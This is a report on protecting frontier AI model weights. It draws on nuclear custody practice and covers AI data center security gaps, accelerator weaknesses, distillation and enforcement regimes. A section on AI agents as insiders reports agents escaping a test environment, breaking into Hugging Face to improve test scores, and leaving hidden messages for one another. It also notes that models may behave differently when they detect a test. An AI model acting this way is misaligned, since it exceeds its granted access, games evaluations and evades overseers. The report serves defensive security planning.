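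The pair works in a *no-lone zone (NLZ)*, which NIST's glossary defines as a space where two or more cleared people must stay within sight of each other whenever anyone is inside. The Air Force lets someone step briefly out of sight if they could not tamper with the weapon from there. But a violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if they do nothing. By that standard, a lab is in violation if one administrator could export a checkpoint alone, even if its logs show no misuse.

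Several of the Air Force's smaller rules would suit a data center. The person who controls the door can't also serve as the second member of a team inside. An unqualified visitor, such as a repair technician, needs a full two-person team as an escort, so a thief posing as a technician would have to corrupt or fool two people. Under a Department of Defense directive, anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information, which concerns ways to defeat a weapon's protections, can't serve on a team that could reach a weapon. A lab could likewise bar the engineers who design its export controls from acting as custodians.

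The same standard applies to approvals through software, such as those under AC-3(2). NIST's glossary definition of *dual authorization* also requires that each person be able to detect a wrong procedure. An approval screen that reads "Export job 4417: approve?" doesn't make that possible. The approver has to see which checkpoint is leaving, where it is going and whose key will encrypt it, and has to know enough to notice if any of these is wrong. Many of Microsoft's digital escorts did not know enough to notice errors.

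### Locks, seals and receipts

Hardware can enforce a two-person rule better than a written policy can. *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, describes key containers with two combination locks, where nobody may have both combinations. According to *Two-man rule*, from President and the Bomb, launching from a missile silo requires two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both.

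Seals reveal that someone has opened a cover, but they don't keep anyone out. The Air Force requires two-person teams to install and check them. Other people must store the unused seals, which makes it harder for someone who breaks a seal to replace it.

The U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.75* (2020), a manual on managing cryptographic keys, describes a system of records in which a central office lists every accountable item and conducts regular inventories. Anyone who receives a key signs for it, and two people sign for a Top Secret key. Users should destroy an old key within 12 hours of its replacement, with a witness present throughout. A lapse in two-person integrity is a reportable incident even if nothing is missing.

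The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) also requires couriers transporting nuclear weapons to document each transfer of custody, so that it is always clear which unit is responsible.

If someone does steal a weapon, a permissive action link should stop them from using it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes this as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Some weapons also destroy their own critical parts if they detect tampering. The protection a code provides still depends on the people who set it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

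Most of these measures have an equivalent for weights:

| Measure for weapons or keys | Equivalent for weights | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| No-lone zone | Nobody enters a data hall alone, and no account can export a checkpoint alone | A remote administrator is not in the room |
| Two combinations on one safe | Several people each hold part of a decryption key | The whole key exists briefly when they combine the parts |
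| Tamper seals | Numbered seals on racks and drives; digital signatures on software | Neither shows that someone copied a file |
| Escorted entry | Two qualified employees accompany each technician | Expensive when parts fail every day |
| Inventories and receipts | A register of every copy, with a named owner and a deletion date | Software makes copies that nobody registers |
| Couriers | Encrypted drives, with the key traveling separately | Protects only the copy in transit |
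| Permissive action link | Weights stay encrypted until an approved accelerator receives the key | Weights have no lock once someone has an unencrypted copy |
| Material accounting | Regular searches for unregistered copies | The lab can search only its own machines |

Two Army rules would save a lab a great deal of work. Once a machine has decrypted a key and cannot release it again, the Army no longer requires anyone to account for that copy. If accelerators could hold weights the same way, a lab would need to register only the encrypted files and keys, not the thousands of copies in accelerator memory. The Army also lets users destroy encrypted material by erasing every copy of the key that encrypted it. A lab could retire a checkpoint by erasing one small key, which would make all the encrypted copies useless, including any that the staff had forgotten.

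### Splitting a key

A lab could give half of a decryption key to each of two people, but it would lose the weights if either lost their half. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, which lets any *m* of *n* people recover a secret while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The lab picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line:

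y = 7 + 3x

It gives one point on the line to each of three custodians:

Alice: x = 1, y = 10  
Bob: x = 2, y = 13  
Carol: x = 3, y = 16

Any two points determine the line. Bob and Carol can work out that the slope is 16 − 13 = 3, and that the line crosses the vertical axis at 13 − (2 × 3) = 7. Alice alone has one point, and lines of every slope pass through it, so for her the secret could be anything. Requiring three people takes a curve determined by three points, and so on. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic with remainders.

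ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware that holds the master signing key for the domain name system. In February 2020 it postponed a signing ceremony because a safe would not open. A lab should expect similar delays, and should choose how many officers to appoint and how many to require so that it can still operate if one resigns and another falls ill in the same week.

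Split keys work best for rare operations, such as opening a backup or unlocking a newly arrived drive, and don't suit a cluster that has to restart failed machines many times a day. The custodians should combine their parts inside protected hardware. If they use an ordinary computer, anyone who controls that computer gets the whole key.

### The SL5 Standard's rules

The SL5 Standard requires dual authorization for critical operations on protected models. According to its *Security Architecture Overview*, two-person integrity also applies to unescorted access to Red Zones, so even a SenL-5 custodian should not be alone in one. This takes more staff than it might seem. For a Red Zone that is open around the clock:

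2 people × 168 hours a week = 336 hours  
336 ÷ 40 hours per person = 8.4 people

Allowing for vacations and sick leave, the lab needs about ten custodians for each zone. If each building on a campus the size of Abilene were one zone, the lab would need 80 custodians.

The standard's closest equivalent to a permissive action link is in the accelerator chip. Data should reach the chip encrypted, and the chip should decrypt it internally and encrypt it again before the host computer can read it. An administrator with full control of the host would then see only encrypted weights.

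Current chips don't fully achieve this. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification still depend on a protected part of the host's processor. Commercial designs also aren't meant to resist physical attacks, while SL5 assumes an attacker who may have an insider in the building. Until chips improve, the two-person rule for the room has to make up for some of these gaps.

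### How much a second person helps

Imagine that a lab has 50 custodians, and each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, whether through bribery, blackmail or a hacked laptop. Assume for now that these chances are independent:

Nobody compromised: 0.99^50 = 60.5%  
At least one: 100% − 60.5% = about 39%  
Exactly one: 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49 = 30.6%  
At least two: 100% − 60.5% − 30.6% = about 9%

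If one custodian can export weights alone, the lab has a 39 percent chance of employing someone who could steal them or let a thief in. A two-person rule cuts this to 9 percent. Reducing the number of custodians helps even more:

| Custodians | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 80 | 55% | 19% |

Staffing every Red Zone around the clock takes 80 custodians on the large campus, which brings the risk back up to 19 percent, as the table shows. The lab can avoid most of this risk by letting custodians approve operations only in their own building. A thief would then need two compromised custodians among the ten in one building, and the chance of this in at least one of the eight buildings is about 3 percent.

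All of these figures are too optimistic, because custodians are not independent. They work together, and some are friends. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s. Before the FBI arrested him in 1985, he had recruited a Navy friend who also handled keys, as well as his own brother and son. Suppose a compromised custodian has a 10 percent chance of recruiting a colleague. With ten custodians, that adds a risk of:

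9.6% × 10% = about 1%

This is more than twice the 0.4 percent that the independent calculation gives.

Approving requests without reading them does much more damage. If approvers accept nine out of ten requests automatically, one bad custodian is nearly enough:

9.6% × 90% = about 8.6%

People approve requests without checking them when they receive dozens a day and nearly all are legitimate. Airport baggage screening has the same problem, and some airports insert images of fake weapons to see whether screeners notice. A lab could occasionally send its approvers false requests and choose the second approver at random from outside the requester's team. It should also keep the number of requests low enough for approvers to read each one.

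Shared software can defeat the rule even if every employee is honest. If both approvals pass through one server, or one company tool manages every custodian's laptop, an intruder who controls that server or tool can forge both approvals. A 1 percent chance of that would again exceed the 0.4 percent risk of two compromised custodians. The lab can reduce this risk by giving custodians separate approval devices that don't depend on its ordinary login system, and by having the hardware that holds the key check both signatures itself.

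### Counting warheads and counting files

Nuclear weapons have serial numbers, so an inventory can show whether one is missing. Plutonium in a factory is harder to track because workers melt it, cut it and dissolve it. Accountants compare what should be there with what they measure:

100.0 kg at the start + 20.0 kg received − 15.0 kg shipped = 105.0 kg expected  
105.0 kg expected − 104.8 kg measured = 0.2 kg unexplained

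When an inventory comes up 0.2 kilograms short, the missing material may be stuck in a pipe, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it. In 1996 the Energy Department reported that such differences had added up to about 2.8 tonnes of plutonium over the previous fifty years, which it attributed mainly to measurement and accounting problems. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so 2.8 tonnes would be enough for about 350.

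Computers can count files exactly, but the count answers a less useful question. A stolen warhead leaves a gap in the inventory, but a copied checkpoint does not. A lab therefore has to look for extra copies. Suppose its register starts the week with 40 copies, and staff make 25 and delete 30:

40 + 25 − 30 = 35 copies expected

If a search finds 36 copies, someone has made one without registering it. That would be a useful warning, but the search covers only the lab's own systems, so it would miss a copy on a foreign server.

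The register can also be wrong. In July 2004 Los Alamos could not find two classified computer disks, and its director stopped most of the laboratory's work. Investigators concluded months later that the disks had never existed, although the laboratory had entered bar codes for them in its inventory.

Weights also differ from warheads in how often they are accessed. A warhead may sit in storage for months, so it is practical to send two people each time. Automated jobs read weights all day with no person present, and nobody could meaningfully approve each read, so the two-person rule has to apply to the program instead. Two people could review each piece of code before the lab signs it for a Weight Enclave. This is a reasonable substitute, but if both reviewers miss a flaw, thousands of machines may run the code before anyone notices.

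Nuclear security also has a second line of defense that model weights lack. If guards fail to keep an intruder away from a weapon, they have orders to regain control of it immediately. A lab can seize a stolen drive, but it can't know whether the thief has already copied the weights.

### The o3 weights at Los Alamos

At least one frontier model has been moved under something like nuclear custody. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced an agreement to put one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories would also use the model there.

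According to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of OpenAI's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. In August 2025, the laboratory confirmed that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network, but did not mention how the weights had arrived (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

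The delivery had several features of nuclear custody, including a courier, guards, locked containers and a secure destination. Neither account mentions encryption, receipts or a two-person rule, which would protect better against an insider, such as someone with a key to the containers. The lab could have reduced the insider risk by encrypting the drives and sending the decryption key separately, split between two people.

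The transfer also left two organizations responsible for the same model. The Defense Department defines custody of a weapon as responsibility for controlling its transfer, its movement and access to it. By that definition, Los Alamos had custody of the copy on Venado, though OpenAI had developed the model. After the machine moved to the classified network, OpenAI would have needed cleared staff to inspect the weights there. It had some cleared staff, since the January agreement provided for cleared OpenAI researchers to advise on safety.

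OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, so commercial servers already held copies when the briefcases arrived, and a thief would have had little reason to attack the armed convoy. The transfer is better evidence that physical delivery to an isolated system is practical than that the model as a whole was secure.

### The Minot–Barksdale incident

Nuclear custody has also failed badly. On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the Air Force planned to retire them. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six had real nuclear ones. The missiles sat overnight on a B-52 bomber at Minot, flew to Louisiana the next day, and stayed on the plane for hours until a crew at Barksdale noticed the mistake. For about 36 hours, nobody knew the warheads had left storage, so nobody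 guarded them as nuclear weapons.

The airmen who took the missiles out of storage, the people who moved and loaded them, and the flight crew could each have prevented this by checking what was inside. An officer on the flight crew checked only the harmless missiles under one wing. Each group apparently assumed that an earlier one had checked. Their failures were not independent, so adding people helped much less than it should have, as with the custodians in the calculation above.

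The Air Force relieved several commanders and removed dozens of airmen from nuclear duties. A Defense Science Board task force found that Minot had stored armed and unarmed missiles in the same building, and that crews had stopped formally signing for missiles when they changed hands. With receipts, someone would have had to write down what each missile contained, though a person in a hurry can sign without looking.

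The two-person rule did not help because nobody thought it applied. The Defense Department has a better procedure for test flights in which a missile carries a realistic dummy warhead, because it doesn't rely on anyone's belief about which missile is which. The department's safety manual requires staff to inspect the seals, look for physical differences between the dummy and a real weapon, and measure the radiation.

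A lab could easily repeat Minot's mistake with a mislabeled checkpoint. If an engineer saves a frontier model in a folder for small test models, and the export controls depend on the folder's label, one person can copy the model to an ordinary server without a second approval. A cryptographic fingerprint would identify only exact copies of a known checkpoint, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. File size is cruder but more reliable. The lab could require two approvals for any export large enough to contain a useful part of the model, whatever its name, until someone shows that it contains something else.

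The crew at Barksdale could confirm that no warheads were missing by counting all six. A lab that found its best model on an ordinary server after 36 hours could delete the file, but would have to rely on the server's logs to tell whether anyone had copied it.

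## Where AI training and serving break the standards' assumptions

After a mistake like the one at Minot, a lab would need logs that may not exist in a large AI cluster, because much of the traffic never passes a point where anyone could record it. Most security standards were developed for offices, databases and ordinary data centers. Two studies from 2026 examine what changes in an AI data center.

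### Two gap analyses

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI* in February 2026. The paper surveys widely used standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audits that many commercial services buy, and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. It examines what they assume about a system's layout, where staff can enforce rules, and what staff can observe. It then compares those assumptions with one kind of site, a data center with a single owner and a single user that only trains frontier models.

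Its main conclusion is that these standards work well in ordinary data centers but were not designed for AI training. It finds gaps in six areas: internal traffic, management systems, hardware and firmware, checkpoints, detection and response, and physical security, including stray electronic signals. It recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and documenting where a cluster needs a substitute for a standard control.

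Limiting the scope to a training-only site with one user keeps the analysis manageable but leaves out commercial sites that serve customers or host several tenants. The Foundation acknowledges that the problem becomes "fractal" once other hardware, owners and uses are included.

NIST's broader study, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which Guo had already helped write an overlay. It divides both into computing, storage, access and management zones. A supercomputer's access zone mainly serves researchers and administrators, while an AI data center's also has a gateway that takes customers' requests and sends back answers. The study uses the comparison to identify 14 threats and six groups of remedies.

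The NIST draft, SP 800-239, covers training, serving and shared machines. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a related project, although its list of threats includes some of these. It makes general recommendations for strong monitoring and human approval of critical actions, but it selects no controls from SP 800-53 and does not specify which attackers the measures should stop. Its figure for how much faster attackers now exploit published flaws has no unit. Guo and Tomlinson present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, which is fair.

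NIST's voluntary draft may still end up in contracts. In its alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that agencies have turned other voluntary NIST publications into procurement requirements. The firm also observes that the draft puts more weight on data center operators than on model owners or tenants. That emphasis is a poor fit for protecting model weights, because a lab that rents its machines knows far more than the operator about which files matter.

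The comment period closed on September 25, 2026, and NIST had not released a final version by early December. Its related work since September has mostly concerned incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announces a report that lists an update of the government's incident response guide as future work. A week later NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, with comments due by December 18. Both could help with one of the Foundation's complaints, that the industry has no common terms for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering.

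### Inside a training cluster

Security standards usually assume that defenders can inspect traffic at a few boundaries. Training breaks this assumption because most of the traffic stays inside. Accelerators exchange adjustments to the weights throughout a run, over very fast links. WWT, a technology supplier, lists 3.6 terabytes per second for the links in Nvidia's newest racks. That is the speed for one accelerator, so a rack of 72 could carry:

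72 × 3.6 = about 259 terabytes per second  
259 × 8 = about 2,070 terabits per second

Inspecting the traffic within a single rack would take about 2,070 devices if each could check one terabit per second, and each device would slow the training run. Many clusters also let one machine read another's memory directly, bypassing the operating system, where security software normally runs. A lab can't easily split a training job into small compartments either, because each accelerator needs results from the others. It can still guard the cluster's outer edge, where traffic is light enough to cap.

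Each server also contains a small separate computer called a baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to restart the server, change its startup settings and install firmware remotely, independently of the main operating system. The controllers share a management network, so an intruder there may be able to reach every server in the cluster. The Foundation wants labs to isolate this network and give it the strictest protection they have. New hardware could increase this risk. StorageReview describes a feature of Nvidia's latest network processor that gives operators a single control point for setting up and isolating large AI systems. An intruder who took over that control point could use it in the same way.

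Firmware is the built-in software that starts a machine and runs its components. It works below the operating system, so malicious firmware can evade ordinary security tools and survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk. The usual response to an intrusion, rebuilding the server from a clean copy, may therefore leave malicious firmware in place. Guo and Tomlinson rank it among the most significant threats to an AI data center.

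Hardware failure affects security partly because it determines how often a lab saves checkpoints. A rule of thumb that John Young published in 1974 gives the interval that wastes the least computing time:

interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

At 12 faults a day, the earlier estimate for a building with 50,000 accelerators, one comes every 120 minutes. Suppose that saving takes one minute and that a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 10 terabytes:

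√(2 × 1 × 120) = about 15 minutes  
96 checkpoints a day × 10 terabytes = 960 terabytes a day

A thief who copies one terabyte of weights adds about 0.1 percent to this traffic, so an alarm for unusual volume would probably miss it. Custody rules work best when copying is rare, but here software copies the weights every 15 minutes. Guo and Tomlinson describe a partial remedy in which the surviving machines redo only the work that a failed machine lost. This would improve security as well as speed if it let labs save fewer checkpoints.

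Failures can also hide sabotage. Some defective chips pass factory tests and then occasionally produce wrong results with no error message, a problem known as silent data corruption. If a model gets worse during a training run, staff have to work out whether the cause is a faulty chip, bad data or sabotage.

Even a correct alarm is expensive to act on. If accelerators cost $3 an hour to rent, stopping a run on 50,000 of them for a day costs:

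50,000 × $3 × 24 = $3.6 million

Stopping a training run is far more disruptive than disconnecting a suspicious office laptop, and a manager who has already stopped two runs over false alarms may hesitate to stop a third. A lab should therefore decide in advance who can stop a run and on what evidence.

### Rented and shared machines

Both gap analyses are based on documents and system designs. The best evidence from tests of real clusters is in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out accelerators. Some providers had left their management networks open to customers. Others had storage or monitoring systems that exposed one customer's information to another. In the worst case, the testers, who owned two customer accounts, used one to run code on the other's machines.

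The flaws exposed information about banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. Most came from outdated software or wrong settings, and the providers have since fixed them or confirmed in writing that they had. SemiAnalysis rates these companies and benefits from the publicity, but its claims are plausible because the mistakes are ordinary ones.

Frontier labs avoid much of this by renting whole machines, which they don't share with other customers, and generally giving the operator read-only access. But a customer with full control of a machine may be able to alter its firmware before returning it. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that an accelerator's memory can keep traces of the last customer's data if nobody clears it properly. A lab should therefore require the provider to check the firmware and clear the memory between customers.

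Shared systems also involve three parties with different interests. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the operator wants protection from harmful code that either might run. Classified systems have less of this problem because one government customer can set the rules for everyone.

### What accelerators lack

In an ordinary server, the host processor controls the devices attached to it, including the accelerators. An intruder who takes over the host can therefore try to read the weights out of an accelerator's memory. The SL5 Standard calls for accelerators that can refuse the host's requests no matter what software the host is running. It also calls for chips that resist physical tampering and for encrypted links between accelerators, so that someone who taps a cable or takes over a switch learns nothing useful.

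Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators are still not fully independent of the host or fully protected against physical attacks, and an attacker can combine the two weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, then used the keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia accelerators.

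Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, closes part of the gap. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every data connection across the rack's 72 accelerators and 36 host processors, which Nvidia describes as extending its protection to the full rack. The SL5 Standard's requirement for encrypted links now looks achievable within a rack. But a building with 50,000 accelerators has about 694 racks, and a lab would also have to encrypt the traffic between them.

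Rubin's security still seems to depend on the host processor. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia credited a security feature of the new host processor for the rack-wide protection. Nvidia makes this processor itself, so the TEE.fail attack may not apply, but a flaw in the host could still expose the weights. Encrypted connections also do not protect data inside an accelerator from someone who attacks the chip. A lab that plans to rely on Rubin should get Nvidia to state in writing which physical attacks the design is meant to withstand.

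A more independent design is technically possible. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator protects its own memory, so nobody has to trust the host. However, turning research into a product takes years, and labs replace hardware gradually. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, July 2026) described a Vera Rubin rack running OpenAI workloads at Nvidia's own laboratory, but many weights will stay on Blackwell machines for some time.

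### Secrecy and public service

Better chips would do little to fix the commercial mismatch. A classified system serves a fairly small group of cleared people with a need-to-know, while an AI lab earns its money by answering queries from strangers.

A records system can control access by checking whether a user may open a particular file. A model has no separate file for each fact or skill, so the lab has to judge each request and answer by its content. Guo and Tomlinson note that requests to AI models tend to be longer and more general than ordinary requests, and that traditional permission checks are often inadequate for them.

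Labs also change their systems much faster than classified operators do. Suppose engineers make 500 code changes a day, and two people spend half an hour reviewing each:

500 × 2 × 0.5 = 500 hours  
500 ÷ 8 = about 63 full-time reviewers

A lab could reduce this by reviewing only the code that runs near the weights, as the SL5 Standard does by confining its strictest rules to Weight Enclaves. But that code includes the software that serves customers, which a company most wants to improve. A new model every few months also adds copies to protect. Like the designers of FedRAMP 20x, Guo and Tomlinson favor automatic, continuous records over occasional audits, though they admit that detailed logging must not slow the computing too much.

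### Imitation through outputs

In a distillation attack, a competitor asks the model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers. The imitation usually falls short on tasks the questions did not cover. The competitor also needs a reasonably good model to start from and the computing power to train it. For a company that already has both, distillation may be easier and less risky than breaking into a Weight Enclave.

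In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, of doing this to its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 = about 670 exchanges per account

A busy programmer could easily send that many. If an average exchange takes up 6,000 bytes, the whole collection comes to:

16,000,000 × 6,000 bytes = 96 gigabytes

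That is less than a tenth the size of a one-terabyte weight file. All of it left as legitimate traffic, so any cap that stopped it would also stop the company's business.

The compilation rule for Restricted Data addresses a similar problem, in which individually harmless facts reveal a secret when combined. But an official applying that rule can see the whole collection, while a lab may not be able to tell whether thousands of accounts belong to one customer or many.

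Labs can make imitation slower and more expensive. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording requests and answers and using AI to screen prompts. A lab can also verify customers' identities, limit heavy use and withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. All of these measures annoy honest customers to some degree, and the lab must also protect the records, which are sensitive.

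### AI agents as insiders

Labs now use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, to write code and run experiments. Guo and Tomlinson count these agents as insiders because they act on their own with access the lab has given them. The model a lab is trying to protect may therefore be acting inside the lab's own defenses, which a warhead in a vault cannot do.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently trying to get better results on a test, not to steal weights. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. OpenAI did not find and clear the messages until early July, and the agents started again within days.

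Existing incident rules work poorly when an authorized AI agent causes harm. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions have this problem. Part of the federal definition covers harm "without lawful authority", but an agent may have a valid login. Another part covers violations of security policy, so a lab could still report many of these cases, but only if its policy anticipated what the agent did.

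NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) introduces a category called the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. If an attacker tricks the agent with a malicious message, the actions count as instructed, so the event falls outside the category. As voluntary practices, the agencies recommend giving agents only the access a task requires, restricting communication among them, building ways to stop them quickly, and giving particular attention to any channel through which agents could copy weights.

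Rules for human insiders carry over only partly to AI agents. A background check has little to examine, since an agent has no debts or relatives abroad. A lab can instead test an agent thousands of times, but a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. Two copies of the same model also can't serve as independent approvers, because they are likely to share flaws. In other ways, agents are easier to control than employees, because a lab can record every command, withdraw access after each task and shut an agent down without worrying about employment law.

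### Which gaps can close

The usual reply to these criticisms is that overlays and new hardware can fix most of them. That is true of many of the technical gaps:

| Gap | What kind of fix | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Standards don't single out checkpoints | Tailoring | Treat every checkpoint store as one of the lab's most sensitive systems |
| Open management networks | Tailoring | Isolate them and require two people to approve firmware changes |
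| Shared or recycled machines | Tailoring | Reserve hardware for weights; check firmware and clear memory between customers |
| Occasional audits of a system that changes daily | Mostly tailoring | Automatic checks of each important safeguard |
| Internal traffic that nobody can inspect | New engineering | Encryption and logging in the chips and network cards |
| Host control of accelerator memory | New engineering | Accelerators that enforce their own isolation |
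| Physical attacks on chips | New engineering | Tamper-resistant packaging; until then, guarded rooms |
| Faults that look like sabotage | New engineering | Chips that test themselves; repeated calculations on different machines |
| Imitation through outputs | Inherent in selling access | Identity checks and usage limits can only slow it |
| Requests from strangers | Inherent in selling access | Screening catches some harmful requests |

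Agents don't fit neatly into any row, because a lab that used them for research would have the problem even if it sold nothing. Tailoring the controls can limit agents' permissions, but reliably detecting an agent that is working around its limits will take new engineering.

Tailoring should come first because it is inexpensive, and the flaws that Nanos and colleagues found suggest that many providers have not yet taken simple security measures. But an overlay cannot create a mechanism that doesn't exist. If it required a lab to inspect all traffic between accelerators, the lab would have to fail the control or agree on a substitute with its assessor. The engineering fixes depend on a few chip companies, and the Foundation warns that buyers have little leverage over them.

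Selling access to a model creates security gaps, and how to handle them is as much a business decision as a security one. A lab could keep its strongest model for internal use or sell it only to vetted customers. Holding a model back for six months would keep its answers from imitators during that time, but the lab would also lose six months of revenue from the model, some of which would have paid for security.

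## Who checks and who enforces

A lab that gives up six months of revenue to protect a model will want to know that its competitors are making similar sacrifices. It can rely on a published standard for this only if someone checks the competitors and can punish those that cheat.

### RAND's study of other industries

To study how to govern AI security, Mitch and colleagues compared US rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the power grid, health records, payment cards, federal cloud services and defense contractors. They also conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration had just taken office.

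The study identifies four elements that a working regime needs: clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, a way to enforce it, and an organization with enough authority, money and expertise to run the regime. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps.

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not draw firm conclusions about which regimes produce the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. Their evidence mostly concerns whether companies followed the rules, so the study is more useful for understanding how regimes fail than for deciding which one a government should copy.

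### How enforcement fails

The power industry began with voluntary standards. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, utilities set up the body now called NERC to write reliability rules. Some companies did not fully follow them. NERC asked for legal powers, and in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout, Congress let it penalize violators. Although the standards were now enforceable, a 2019 government review found that those on cybersecurity still fell short of recognized best practice.

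Security rules for chemical plants were binding from the start, but officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. Guidance for AI labs would become outdated much sooner. The chemical program's legal authority expired in 2023, so nobody can now enforce its rules.

FedRAMP had too few people for the number of cloud companies that applied. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that authorizations rose by 60 percent between 2019 and 2023, but some agencies were still using unauthorized services. Mitch and colleagues attribute some of this unauthorized use to delays.

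The shortage was worse in health care, where the privacy law covers more than a million organizations. At one point the responsible office had 60 investigators:

1,000,000 organizations ÷ 60 investigators = about 16,700 each

In the early years, the office relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Auditors later found similar gaps among defense contractors before CMMC.

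Inspection would be easier in AI because there are so few frontier labs. An office with 60 investigators could permanently station several at each lab instead of choosing which of thousands of companies to visit, though it would have trouble hiring people who understand large AI clusters.

### Three kinds of checking

A company can certify itself, hire a private assessor, or submit to a government official. The methods compare roughly as follows:

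| | Self-certification | Private assessor | Government accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | None | Partial, since the company usually chooses and pays the assessor | Strongest, unless the government already depends on the product |
| Expertise | Knows the system best, but may overlook familiar faults | Good on ordinary security; limited experience of AI clusters | Best knowledge of foreign intelligence services; limited experience of AI clusters |
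| Speed | Days or weeks | Usually months | Often a year or more |
| Sanction | Internal discipline, unless the company lies to the government | Can refuse a favorable report | Can withhold or withdraw approval; some agencies can also impose fines |

FedRAMP combines the second and third methods, so each should catch what the other misses. In March 2026 ProPublica described a case in which neither worked well. It involved Government Community Cloud High, a set of Microsoft office services for sensitive government data.

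In 2020 FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Reviewers suggested starting with email alone, but former members of the team said they never got enough detail even for that. One former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed either. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment.

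By late 2024, the reviewers had written that they lacked confidence in judging the system's overall security. FedRAMP authorized it anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because much of the government was already using it.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation. John Bergin, the company's main contact with the reviewers, called their requests a "rock fetching exercise" because FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. His complaint about the process is fair, but reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

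The private assessors had an obvious conflict of interest. FedRAMP knew this and had encouraged them to report privately anything they were unwilling to tell their clients. ProPublica reported separately that the Defense Department's cloud program also relies on assessors whom the vendor hires and pays. A regime for AI labs could reduce the conflict fairly cheaply by having labs pay into a common fund and having the overseer choose the assessor and rotate firms every few years.

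FedRAMP's own problem is harder to fix. An official who finds a serious flaw in a model after half the government has adopted it will face great pressure to approve the model anyway. The official has far more power before the lab trains or deploys the model, while customers can still go elsewhere. FedRAMP also now has fewer people to resist that pressure, with about two dozen employees and a $10 million annual budget.

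### When a lab accredits itself

Under the SL5 Standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its buildings, which is the weakest of the three methods. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much assurance this gives.

Self-accreditation lets a lab begin now. A good security officer also knows the building, can inspect it every day, and can approve a repair without waiting months for an outside inspector to visit.

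But the officer who certifies the building works for the lab that wants it open. Suppose a lab has spent $2 billion on a data hall and, three days before a training run, the officer finds that the shielding around the cooling pipes leaks. A government official could refuse accreditation and keep their job. The lab's officer could also refuse, but the chief executive could overrule or replace them without telling anyone outside the company. Because adopting the standard is voluntary, it has no penalty for a false certification.

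The arrangement is weakest against the attacker SL5 is meant to stop. An intelligence service that recruited the site security manager would control both the building and the assessment of whether it is secure.

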